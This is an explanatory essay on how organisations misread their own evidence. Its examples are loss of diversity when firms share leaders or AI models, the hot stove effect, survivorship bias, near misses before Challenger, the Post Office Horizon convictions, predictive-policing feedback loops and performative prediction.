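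In one version, a stuck firm copies part of the best performer among ten neighbours. In another, it consults a shared catalogue of practices that several leading firms have in common, works out how well each would suit its own operations, and adopts the best. Almirall and Tucci measured diversity as the share of firms with a unique set of decisions, which started at about 0.98 in both versions. Over 200 rounds, it fell by 0.140 when firms copied leaders and by 0.060 when they chose from the catalogue. The versions differ in several ways, including where ideas come from and whether firms test them first, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference kept diversity higher.

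The firm's own judgment mattered to performance. When the simulation forced firms to adopt whichever practice had the most support among the leaders, the best solution any firm found was worse. The imposed practice did not make the firms more alike, because it suited them differently and they repaired the damage in different ways.

In some runs, Almirall and Tucci also simulated a changing world by redrawing the value of every decision halfway through. Immediately afterwards, 93.4% of the practices in the catalogue were still common enough among leading firms to stay there. Yet choosing the most suitable practice was practically no better than making a random change of the same size. The variation in how well practices suited different firms had fallen to 58.1% of its earlier level.

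Some of this is built into the model, because the values change instantly and the firms have no time to respond. The catalogue recovered most of its usefulness within about twenty rounds as firms adapted, but average performance after the change was worse when the researchers deliberately kept old entries in it. A company that judges a practice by how many successful firms use it can likewise be slow to notice that the practice has stopped working.

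Almirall and Tucci suggest that firms drawing ideas from the same generative AI model resemble firms copying the same leader. They offer this only as an illustration, and their own model contains no AI.

### Do firms that share an AI source lose variety?

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared product ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4 with ideas from people on a product design course. The products had to suit college students and cost less than $50. Potential customers were more willing to buy the AI's products on average, and its ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth, but they were more similar to one another. A firm that needs one good product would gladly accept more similar ideas in exchange for better ones, but if all the firms in an industry use the same model, they could end up with many versions of the same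 few products.

Much of the lost variety can be recovered. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produced more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's. Pooling ideas from different companies' models increased variety, as did asking a model to answer as many different kinds of people. Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 brought coverage of the possibilities close to the human level, although some areas that people explored remained hard for the AI to reach.

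Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found a similar pattern in science. They gave AI research agents, which read papers and propose studies, sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 research ideas. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 or one of four smaller open models. Within a research area, the average distance in meaning between two ideas was 0.554 for the AI and 0.599 for human papers. The AI's ideas also stayed closer to the five papers they started from, at a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited one of those five.

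Mixing sources helped less than it did with product ideas. Ideas from different AI models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes only about a third of the gap with people. Instructions to be original had a mixed effect. In one system, the agents had instructions to produce ideas unlike anything seen before. Their ideas moved furthest from the starting papers but were also the most alike of any system's. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) likewise reports that agents settled on unpromising approaches too early, even though the researchers had asked them to spend a minimum time exploring.

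The comparison with human papers is somewhat unfair to the AI. Scientists who later cited one of the five papers had not necessarily set out to build on it, so their work would naturally range more widely. A more distant idea also isn't necessarily more valuable, since it may be irrelevant.

Similarity matters most when firms need to make different choices or avoid making the same mistake. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reviews evidence of both problems. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that when firms adopt the same algorithm, society can end up worse off even if that algorithm is better than any alternative each firm has, because the firms' errors then coincide. In recent coordination experiments, language models kept making similar choices when the rewards favoured different ones, whereas people diverged. In the article's own simulated freight market, AI shippers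 all favoured the same carriers at first, but whether that consensus lasted depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded, which gives a reason for hope.

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that several common objections fail and that the remaining ones are not decisive in general. A shared source is easier to defend if it is much more accurate than the alternatives, since a firm that abandons it for variety may make more mistakes.

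### Can AI widen the search?

AI can make unfamiliar research areas easier to explore. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite a study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on those with known structures. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, examined over a million papers published between 2004 and 2024. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. This is an association, and stronger research teams may have adopted AI sooner.

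*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reaches a less favourable conclusion from 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted work was concentrated in areas rich in data. Bazzichi and colleagues report that the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' findings, because each paper can combine ideas in a more original way while the papers as a group cover fewer subjects.

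Economic theory doesn't settle which effect will be stronger. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, which encourages radical research. But it also helps rivals overtake each invention sooner, which reduces the reward for risky inventions. Under some conditions, more automation therefore favours radical research at first and incremental research later. Bazzichi and colleagues note that models by the economist Joshua Gans imply the reverse order, with moderately capable AI favouring incremental work and highly capable AI favouring novelty.

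The way people use AI may matter more than how much they use it. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to explore as a skill that itself needs practice. Let z be this ability and s the amount of exploring people do, both between 0 and 1. In Battu's illustration, ability changes at the rate

4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z.

The first term is what people gain from exploring and the second is what they lose when they don't. AI lowers s when it gives people a finished answer, but can raise it by offering competing hypotheses for them to test. If s stays below 0.5, ability decays towards zero.

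Battu warns that removing the AI may not bring the ability back, because people with very little of it gain little from practice. This is less alarming in Battu's own illustration, where s returns to 0.85 without AI and ability then recovers from any level above about 0.05. Removing the AI would fail to restore an organisation's ability to explore only if it had lost around 95% or more of that ability. However, Battu did not estimate these numbers from data, and the real threshold could be much higher.

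Ordinary performance figures would not reveal such a loss. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 sets of instructions that Yahoo wrote to tell AI agents how the company does particular software tasks. In a survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. That is a real gain from exploitation, but time saved on existing procedures can't show whether a better one is going untried.

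## Why do some mistaken beliefs never get corrected?

A company that never tries a new method can't find out how good it is. Even a company that tries one may misjudge it, because the first results influence how much more evidence the company sees. People stop using what disappointed them, failed firms drop out of sight, and most organisations' records are too short to contain the worst disasters. In all these cases, the evidence as a whole can be misleading even if every observation is accurate.

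### The hot stove effect

People undervalue options that disappointed them early, because they then avoid those options and get no evidence that would correct the mistake. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) described this problem in organisations and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

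Suppose the coffee company tries a new supplier of beans. Each delivery is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 compared with one from the current supplier, so the new supplier's true value is 0. A manager stops ordering if the first delivery is bad, but otherwise orders once more and averages the two results.

| First delivery | Second delivery | Chance | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | none | 1/2 | −1 |
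| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | +1 |

The average belief is ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = −0.25, although the true value is 0. If the disappointed managers had also ordered again, half of them would have moved from −1 to 0, and the average belief would have been correct.

Each of these managers has read their own results correctly. If a hundred of them pooled their records, the lucky half would contribute two deliveries each and the unlucky half only one, for a total of about 150 deliveries with an average value of 0. The error comes from giving every manager's opinion equal weight, however little experience it is based on.

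Patience helps less than one might expect. Suppose that the supplier is actually better than the present one, with 60% of deliveries worth +1, and that managers keep ordering until their running total falls below zero. Let r be the chance that the total ever falls one point below its starting level. Either the first delivery is bad, or it is good and the total must later fall by one point twice, so

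r = 0.4 + 0.6r².

The relevant solution is r = 2/3, so two thirds of the managers eventually abandon a supplier they should have kept, most of them after the first delivery. If only 40% of deliveries were good, every manager would eventually leave. Managers who follow this rule therefore always discover when they have overrated a supplier, but many who underrate one never correct the mistake.

Denrell and March conclude that this kind of learning works against risky and novel options in particular. If deliveries were worth +5 or −5, the average belief in the first example would be −1.25. A company can therefore look risk-averse even if nobody who works there dislikes risk. Novel options are at a further disadvantage because people usually get poor results until they have practised, as with the coffee company's scheduling software.

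### Cutting back without stopping

Companies often reduce their use of a disappointing option without dropping it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but still hires a few from another when it can't fill its vacancies. He proves that beliefs remain biased as long as people sample an option more after good results than after bad ones.

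In his illustration, results have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two results, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero.

The bias arises because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two results average +1, ten more results with an expected value of 0 bring the overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single further result brings it up only to −2/3. For a learner who takes k initial results, then h more after a positive average or l more after a negative one, the expected error is

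−σ√k(h − l) / [√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the results. The error disappears if h equals l. It also shrinks if the first trial is larger. With 20 initial results instead of two, it would be about −0.025, less than a fifth of its former size.

Denrell cites good experimental support for the hot stove effect in individuals. Psychologists have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since someone who refuses to trust a stranger doesn't find out whether the stranger would have honoured that trust. He also cites field data on executives' risk-taking and work on online reviews, where buyers avoid badly reviewed products and so write few new reviews of them. This evidence is weaker for organisations, where several people may try the same option and share their results.

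### Does careful reasoning remove the bias?

The learners described so far trust an average of three results as much as an average of twelve. Bayesian learners start with a reasonable estimate and revise it according to the strength of the evidence, so they give less weight to the smaller sample. Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average even if they sample less after bad results. Yet in his model most of them still end up with a below-average opinion of the option.

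A smaller example shows how both can be true. Suppose a new supplier is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 a month compared with the present one, and a month's trial is right 75% of the time. After a bad trial, a Bayesian manager puts the chance that the supplier is good at 25%, estimates its value at −0.5 and stops. After a good trial, the manager runs a second. Two good trials raise the estimate to +0.8, while one good and one bad bring it back to 0.

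Half of all managers end at −0.5, 31.25% at +0.8 and 18.75% at 0. The average is exactly 0 even though pessimists outnumber optimists, because the optimists have more evidence and therefore stronger opinions.

Denrell's simulations use the same rule of two initial results followed by either ten more or one more. When the random variance of results equals the variance in true quality between options, 53.4% of Bayesian learners end up with a negative belief, although only half of the options are worse than average. With five times as much random variance, 57.7% do.

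These learners underestimate the option, as Denrell puts it, only in the sense that their beliefs fall below the average for all options more than half of the time. In his model, a Bayesian learner's remaining uncertainty is symmetrical around the final belief, so the true value of that learner's own option is as likely to be below the belief as above it. A well-informed Bayesian therefore has no reason to revise every negative opinion upwards. But someone who counted how many Bayesian managers think poorly of new suppliers would still get too gloomy a picture.

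### Why failed firms make risk look good

The hot stove effect makes people too pessimistic about options they have abandoned. Learning from other organisations can make them too optimistic about risky practices, because the firms those practices ruined are no longer there to study. Denrell analysed this problem, the undersampling of failure, in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003).

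Suppose 100 firms spread their money across many products and each earn $2 million a year. Another 100 stake everything on one product, and each has an equal chance of earning $10 million or losing $10 million. The second strategy is worse because it earns nothing on average. But the firms that lose $10 million close. A researcher who surveys the industry the next year finds 100 diversified firms earning $2 million and about 50 focused firms earning $10 million, and concludes that focusing on one product adds $8 million a year. Surveying more surviving firms would only make the researcher more confident in this mistake.

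Denrell shows that a risky practice unrelated to performance among all firms can appear to improve performance among the survivors. Concentrated investments will look better than diversified ones, and unreliable, poorly informed practices will look better than reliable, well-informed ones. Precautions will look worse than they are if their main benefit is to keep firms from closing, because a comparison of survivors omits most of that benefit but includes the cost.

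Krakovsky (2004), in an account of this work for Stanford's business school, describes how Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders persisted after early failures and won support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought someone would also need persistence and the ability to win support to fail spectacularly. He makes the same point about the popular advice to focus on a core business, noting that Kodak and Xerox did so too and performed poorly.

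Missing data is only part of the problem. Denrell told Krakovsky that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when they know as much about the failed firm as the successful one. Some experts on "best practices" told him they hadn't looked at failures because they were interested in success.

Focus and persistence may still help firms, but Denrell argues that success stories would look much the same if they didn't, so readers need to know how many firms with the same qualities failed. The bias is smaller when fewer firms disappear. In an industry where unprofitable firms survive for years, a survey would include most of the bad results.

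Watching other firms can also correct a firm's own mistakes. In *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials*, Park and Puranam used computer simulations to show that learners can benefit from one another even if none of them knows more than the rest, because learning from others makes up for known weaknesses of learning by doing. For example, a company that dropped a supplier after one bad delivery might notice that a competitor is still happy with it. Firms need to see others' ordinary results as well as their successes to learn from them in this way.

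### Promotion selects the lucky

Organisations also select among their own members, promoting managers who have had better results than those they pass over. Levinthal and March treat each result as a mixture of capability and luck, and point out that this selection makes senior people's experience unrepresentative. Luck averages out across all managers, but the successful ones have had more good luck than they should expect in future.

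To see how large the effect could be, suppose that capability and luck contribute equally to managers' results, that each varies independently on a bell curve, and that a firm promotes the top tenth by last year's results. The promoted managers' capability is on average 1.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the firm is picking better people. Their luck was also 1.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, but it will probably be ordinary next year, so they will on average lose half their lead over their former colleagues.

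This is one source of the overconfidence about risk that Levitt and March saw in senior managers. Levinthal and March add that organisations reinforce it by telling stories that make a venture's success seem inevitable. The people who could have described how a similar venture went wrong have often left or lost influence.

Levinthal and March see a possible benefit in leaders who underestimate risk. Successful organisations often explore too little, and these leaders may try things that more realistic ones would refuse. Their optimism could therefore offset part of the hot stove effect. However, the two errors need not be equal in size, and they may concern different options. For example, the same executives could be too pessimistic about a supplier that once disappointed them and too optimistic about a merger.

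### What a hundred safe runs prove

Rare disasters cause a different sampling problem, because most people who run a serious risk never see it materialise. If the chance of disaster on each run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100, this falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

An organisation with a hundred safe runs and no other evidence can't rule out a risk of about 3% per run at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of safe runs, so ruling out a risk above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 safe runs.

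Now suppose the true risk is one in 1,000, and many organisations each make a hundred runs and estimate the risk from their own records. About 90% of them see no disaster and estimate a risk of zero. The others see at least one and estimate 1% or more, which is at least ten times too high. The average estimate is exactly right, as it was for Denrell's Bayesians, but the typical organisation is too confident. If a disaster also destroys the organisation that suffers it, only records without disasters remain, and even the average estimate is too low.

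Levinthal and March think experience probably makes nuclear safety engineers overconfident. Major accidents are so rare that most engineers can work for decades without one and come to believe they are better at preventing accidents than they are. Experience has the opposite effect where success is rare. Most scientists never make a major discovery, so they probably underestimate their chances of making one.

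### How a near miss becomes proof of safety

Many disasters come after warnings, so organisations can learn from more than counts of disasters. A near miss is an event in which only luck prevented a failure. It can reveal a danger that doesn't show up in a record of successes and failures, but only if people treat it as a warning.

The American space agency NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a vehicle before Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. By the calculation above, 24 safe flights could not rule out a risk of about 12% per flight. The shuttle programme eventually lost two vehicles in 135 missions. If the risk had been two in 135 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 70%, so a clean early record was likely even for a vehicle that dangerous.

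NASA also had more specific evidence. The accident began at a rubber seal, or O-ring, in one of the booster rockets. Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* recounts that managers had known of weaknesses in these seals since 1977, and that engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches. The damage had never been bad enough to cause a catastrophe, and NASA kept flying. In its flight reviews, it treated those successful launches as evidence that the seals were safe. But the design did not allow for any damage, so the damage meant that the engineers did not fully understand how the seals behaved.

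What managers learn from a damaged seal depends heavily on what they record. Suppose a sound design shows damage on 2% of flights and never fails, while a flawed design shows damage without failing on 30% of flights and fails on another 5%. When a shuttle returns with a damaged seal, the odds that the design is flawed should be multiplied by 15. If managers record only that the shuttle returned, they multiply those odds by 0.95 instead and are mildly reassured.

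People seem to have trouble making this distinction even when they have all the facts. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students as well as NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants gave similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, and both differed significantly from the ratings after a failure. People who judged their colleagues this way would be unlikely to investigate a decision that avoided failure only by luck.

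In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether near misses also change what people do next. Participants who knew about earlier near misses perceived less risk and chose a riskier option more often than participants without this information. The analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, as they might reasonably have done after learning that the system had survived. A manager might therefore quote the same official risk as before but act as if it had fallen.

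These experiments don't show how often an organisation with inspectors and formal reviews would make the same mistake, but the similar ratings from NASA staff suggest that working in a high-risk field offers little protection. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, from an association of workplace health specialists, says that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing them as warnings beforehand. How people describe the event probably matters too. In later research, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin distinguish near misses seen as disasters that did not occur, which encourage risk-taking, from those seen as disasters that almost happened, which encourage precautions.

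Tinsley has also written that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. Investigators who start from disasters will find these warnings, but not the near misses that led to nothing. To know how alarming a near miss should be, an organisation has to compare how often disaster follows a near miss with how often disaster follows an uneventful run.

### Is the bias a price worth paying?

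Avoiding an option that looks bad is often sensible. Denrell says it would make no sense to keep testing an option a fixed number of times after the first few trials had shown a much lower payoff than the alternatives. Some good options are missed this way, but thoroughly testing every option that looks bad could reduce payoffs more.

The Bayesian manager's choice of supplier shows when stopping pays. After one bad trial, another month with the new supplier has an expected cost of 0.5. The second trial will be good with probability 0.375, which only brings the estimate back to 0. If a third trial is also good, which then has a probability of 0.5, the supplier is worth an expected 0.5 a month from then on. If the manager could keep using the supplier for N further months, the expected gain from persisting is

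−0.5 + 0.375 × 0.5 × 0.5 × N,

which is positive only if N is at least six. A café that will close in the spring should give up after the first bad trial. A company that expects to buy beans for ten years should not, and if it does, the lost value is a mistake and not a price of efficient search.

Retesting rejected options has a drawback for the same reason. Denrell and March find that the hot stove effect weakens when people adapt more slowly, less precisely or with poorer recall, but these changes also make people more likely to stay with options that are bad in both the short and long run. Levinthal and March add that a firm bears the loss from its own failed trials, while other firms can copy its successful ones. A firm may therefore stop testing at the right time for itself but too soon for its industry.

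*Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation study of how organisations search, offers a partial remedy. It separates how fast an organisation changes its opinions from how often it deliberately tries options it thinks inferior. Where results were noisy, the organisations that did well changed their opinions slowly but nearly always chose the option they currently thought best. Suppose a company values a good supplier at +0.5 and then receives a delivery worth −1. If the company gives the new result half of the weight, its estimate falls to −0.25 and it drops the supplier. If it gives the new result a fifth of the weight, its estimate falls only to +0.2 and it keeps the supplier, although a series of bad deliveries would still lead it to leave.

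This advice doesn't suit every problem. Thomas Edison could easily tell whether a light-bulb filament glowed well enough, but he had difficulty finding the right material among a huge number of candidates. In the simulations, deliberate exploration works better for such problems, because an organisation otherwise stops looking once it has found something satisfactory.

Repeating past choices can also be rational for reasons unrelated to the hot stove effect. In *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, Meyer and Zwiebel (2007) model a firm that fills each senior post by promoting a junior employee or hiring an untested outsider. The firm sees only the joint output of its senior and junior staff. If it already knows how good the senior is, it can judge the junior more accurately, so each promotion improves the next decision, while an outside hire loses this advantage. When promotion has no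 immediate advantage over outside hiring, each promotion makes the next one more likely, even for a perfectly rational firm. Two similar firms could therefore end up with very different promotion standards without either making a mistake, so an observer couldn't infer bias from the pattern alone.

Even when it is right to stop trying something, that decision doesn't justify a confident belief about it. A manager can reasonably stop ordering from a supplier after one bad delivery, but the purchasing manual should record "one bad delivery" rather than "poor supplier", so that later staff can reconsider the supplier when the company grows and can afford more tests.

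The efficient-search argument is also much weaker for the other biases. A researcher who ignores failed firms may save some effort, but studying them wouldn't require any more firms to fail. NASA, too, had already carried out the launches and inspected the seals, so it could learn from the damage without taking any further risk.

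## What happens when a decision creates the evidence used to judge it?

NASA could have learned from its damaged seals because its managers' beliefs about them did not affect the damage. Learning is harder when an organisation's decisions produce the results it later uses to judge them. The coffee company sent its best salespeople to large offices, and the contracts they won there seemed to justify the decision. The British Post Office did something similar with criminal convictions.

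### Convictions as evidence for the software

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a conventional accounting system with no AI in it, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to make good any losses. Errors in the software sometimes made money appear to be missing when it wasn't. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), finds that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew this before the rollout. It also finds that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known. The Post Office still maintained, for practical purposes, that the data was always accurate, and relied on it to prosecute people from 2000 to 2013. The inquiry concludes that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and that many thousands were held responsible for losses that never happened.

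The Post Office then treated the convictions as evidence about the software. In an internal report, its head of product and branch accounting, Rod Ismay (2010), counted 230 criminal cases that had gone to court since 2005. Of these, 169 ended in a finding of guilt, 18 in a caution and one in an acquittal, and 42 did not go ahead. Ismay took this record as evidence that the subpostmasters were guilty and Horizon was not at fault.

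Convictions could support the view that Horizon was sound only if they were less likely when the software was faulty. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Hamilton Others v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that the prosecutions it classed as "Horizon cases" had no evidence of a shortfall apart from Horizon's own figures. The Post Office had also failed to disclose known problems that defendants could have used to challenge those figures. A court in that position would convict about as readily with faulty software as with sound software. If the chance of a conviction is 73% in both cases, each conviction multiplies the odds that Horizon is sound by 0.73/0.73, or 1, so even 169 convictions leave the odds unchanged.

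Many defendants pleaded guilty, but their pleas were no better as evidence. Josephine Hamilton faced one charge of theft and 14 of false accounting. The Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft, but the Post Office agreed to drop that charge only if she admitted false accounting, repaid about £36,600 and did not blame the computer. Bargains like this kept complaints about Horizon out of the record that Ismay consulted. The court observed that each successful prosecution appeared to reinforce Horizon's reliability, and that the Post Office then argued that no earlier challenge had succeeded.

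Ismay was also reassured that accounting corrections came to less than 0.01% of transactions. But prosecutors don't see a random sample of transactions. Suppose the software created a large false shortfall in only one of every 10,000 monthly branch accounts. The Post Office had about 12,000 branches, so this would happen about 14 times a year, while roughly 40 cases a year went to court. A system that was right 99.99% of the time could therefore have accounted for about a third of the prosecutions.

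The Post Office received evidence against Horizon almost as soon as the system arrived, when subpostmasters began complaining. In a dispute that began in 2001, the defence produced a report on how Horizon could have caused an error, and the Post Office, which had not kept the transaction logs it needed to reply, settled for £187,000. Ismay's report presents this as a lesson about keeping logs. It also records why the Post Office decided against an independent review. Prosecutors would have to disclose any such review in court, current prosecutions would have to stop if it suggested that the Post Office doubted its own system, and past convictions would come into question. Every conviction added to the damage the Post Office would suffer if it found a fault in Horizon. By then the organisation was in lock-in, in which an error persists because correcting it has become too damaging or because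 nothing reveals it.

Concealment clearly played a large part in Horizon, so it is not a clean case of honest people misreading their results. The Court of Appeal made no finding on whether the individuals involved believed in the system or suppressed their doubts. According to The Independent, Ismay told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that his task had been to set out the reasons for assurance, and he denied that his report was a whitewash. The inquiry has yet to publish its remaining volumes, which should give more detail on who knew what. But a new manager who knew nothing of the concealment and sincerely studied the conviction record would have been wrongly reassured.

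The decisive check came in 2019, when a High Court judge ruled for a group of about 555 claimants. BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, and other organisations want a review of the legal presumption that computer evidence is accurate. That presumption makes convictions especially poor evidence of whether a computer system is accurate, because the courts assumed that it was.

### Patrols that find crime where they go

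Horizon's figures were false, but this kind of loop can also run on accurate records. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then add to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with a version of the Pólya urn whose two colours stand for districts A and B. The ball drawn each day decides which district the precinct's only officer patrols, and another ball of that colour is added only if the officer discovers a crime. No ball is added for the unpatrolled district, however much crime it has.

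If two districts have equal crime rates, the split of patrols between them is arbitrary, as with the two equally good sales pitches, and the police never learn that the districts are alike. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, B should get about 52% of the patrols in proportion to crime, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends up with all of them.

That result describes the very long run. As with sales pitches that succeed almost equally often, the leading colour takes over slowly. The ratio of A's balls to B's halves only when the total number of days has grown about 2,048-fold. A precinct that had used the system for a year would need about another two thousand years to halve its ratio. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck would matter far more than the one-point difference in crime.

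The takeover is faster when the gap is wider and the software relies on recent records. Ensign and colleagues simulated districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. The police had logged 609 incidents in the district with the most and seven in another chosen at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. The estimated rates were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, so a fair division would have sent 61% of patrols to the first district. After 1,000 simulated days, it was getting practically all of them. Each record had a 1% chance of dropping out of the data each day, which speeds up the process because new records replace old ones instead of adding to them. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when no records are dropped.

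Police also learn about crime from residents, who may call whether or not a patrol is nearby. In a comparison of Oakland's two busiest districts, a fair division would give the first district 56.7% of patrols. If the model gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, its formula assigns that district about 60%. Reports therefore remove most of the error, but only if people in every district report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't.

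Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. Suppose officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B. The software then keeps a crime discovered in A with probability 10% and one discovered in B with probability 90%. New records arrive from A at 0.9 × 0.1 times its crime rate, and from B at 0.1 × 0.9 times its crime rate. The multipliers are equal, so the new records differ only as much as the crime rates do. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing product, with the same filter on its input. Its predictions then fluctuated around the right shares.

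The correction allows for how often police look in a district but not for how hard they look. If officers stopped twice as many people on each visit to A and found twice as many offences, the corrected records would still make A appear to have twice as much crime. The coffee company's success rates had the same flaw, since they allowed for the number of attempts but not for who made them.

No police force took part in these tests. They show that such software would send patrols to the wrong places if crimes entered its records as the model assumes and officers went where the software sent them. Earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which Ensign and colleagues cite as showing the problem, was also a simulation. To find out whether a real city has had a runaway feedback loop, researchers would need its patrol records and a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police, such as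 a survey of victims.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Patrols in the urn model affect which crimes the police see, but not how many people commit them. Many forecasts, however, change the event itself. Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it to make decisions changes the outcomes it was meant to predict.

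A model is *performatively stable* if no other settings would have better predicted the data that the world produces when people use that model. It is *performatively optimal* if its average error on that data is lower than the average error any other model would have on the data that would result from using that other model instead. An organisation that retrains a model on last year's results can check only for stability, because it has no data on what would have happened if people had used other models.

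A stable model can be harmful. Suppose a school predicts each pupil's chance of passing an exam and offers places in a revision class accordingly, so that a pupil with a forecast of p gets a place with probability p. There are enough places for everyone. Pupils are all alike, and 80% of them pass with the class and 20% without it. The pass rate is therefore

0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.2 + 0.6p.

If the school starts with a forecast of 30%, 38% pass. It retrains the model to predict 38%, and about 43% pass. With further retraining, the forecast and the pass rate converge on 50%.

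| Forecast for every pupil | Pupils who pass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 38% | 0.242 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

A forecast of 50% is perfect by the ordinary test of matching the data. But it also has the largest squared error of any forecast the school could have used, and 30 more pupils in every hundred fail than if the school had expected everyone to pass. Minimising the error wouldn't reliably help, because forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same error, but four times as many pupils fail with a forecast of 0%. The school could discover its mistake by comparing pupils who took the class with those who didn't, but checking the model's accuracy would give it no reason to do so.

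In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo proves a general version of this. A forecast can pass every calibration test, including within subgroups, yet explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest error of any available model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for stable models converge on the worst one. Perdomo notes that designers can instead score a model by the outcomes it brings about, which for the school would mean counting passes. Someone then has to decide which outcomes are good, which seemed unnecessary when models were scored by accuracy.

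### Self-confirming and self-defeating predictions

The school's forecasts are partly self-confirming, because a higher forecast leads to more passes. A self-defeating prediction makes the outcome it predicts less likely. For example, *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes an epidemic forecast that prompts drastic public health measures. Because the measures work, the forecast then appears to have been wrong.

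In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. Perdomo recounts how later economists showed that a forecast can allow for these reactions. Suppose that if officials predict x thousand cases of a disease, people take precautions and 100 − x thousand occur. A prediction of 80,000 leads to 20,000 cases, and a prediction of 20,000 leads to 80,000. Officials who published the last result as their next prediction would alternate between the two forever, but a prediction of 50,000 would come true. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn forecasts that match their outcomes in this sense, even if people react abruptly, though it may have to choose its predictions partly at random.

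*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that a hospital that predicts a disease usually hopes to prevent it, and that actions based on the prediction can worsen the model's measured performance. Suppose 1,000 patients have a 40% risk of a dangerous infection and another 1,000 have a 10% risk. A model correctly identifies the first group, and preventive treatment cuts their risk to 10%. The records now show about 100 infections in each group, so the model appears to have failed to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If the hospital scrapped the model on that evidence and stopped the treatment, there would be about 300 more infections among the next 2,000 such patients.

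A bad prognosis can come true because it leads doctors to withhold treatment. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain brain injury survive with intensive care and 5% survive without it. In the past, doctors gave intensive care to half of them, so 22.5% survived, and a model trained on those records predicts a 22.5% chance of survival for the next patient. The hospital then reserves intensive care for patients with at least a 25% chance. None of these patients qualify, so 5% survive, and the retrained model predicts 5%.

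This model is now more accurate than one in a hospital that treated everyone. Its average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, while a correct forecast of 40% survival would have an error of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Death is easier to predict because the hospital has made it nearly certain by withholding treatment. For every hundred patients, 35 die who would have lived with treatment.

Self-confirming predictions are the more dangerous kind for an organisation that learns from its results. If the first hospital scraps a good warning system, infections rise, which harms patients but gives the staff a reason to ask what changed. At the second hospital, the records soon contain no recent patients who had the injury and received intensive care, so the staff could learn of their mistake only from old records, another hospital or a deliberate trial.

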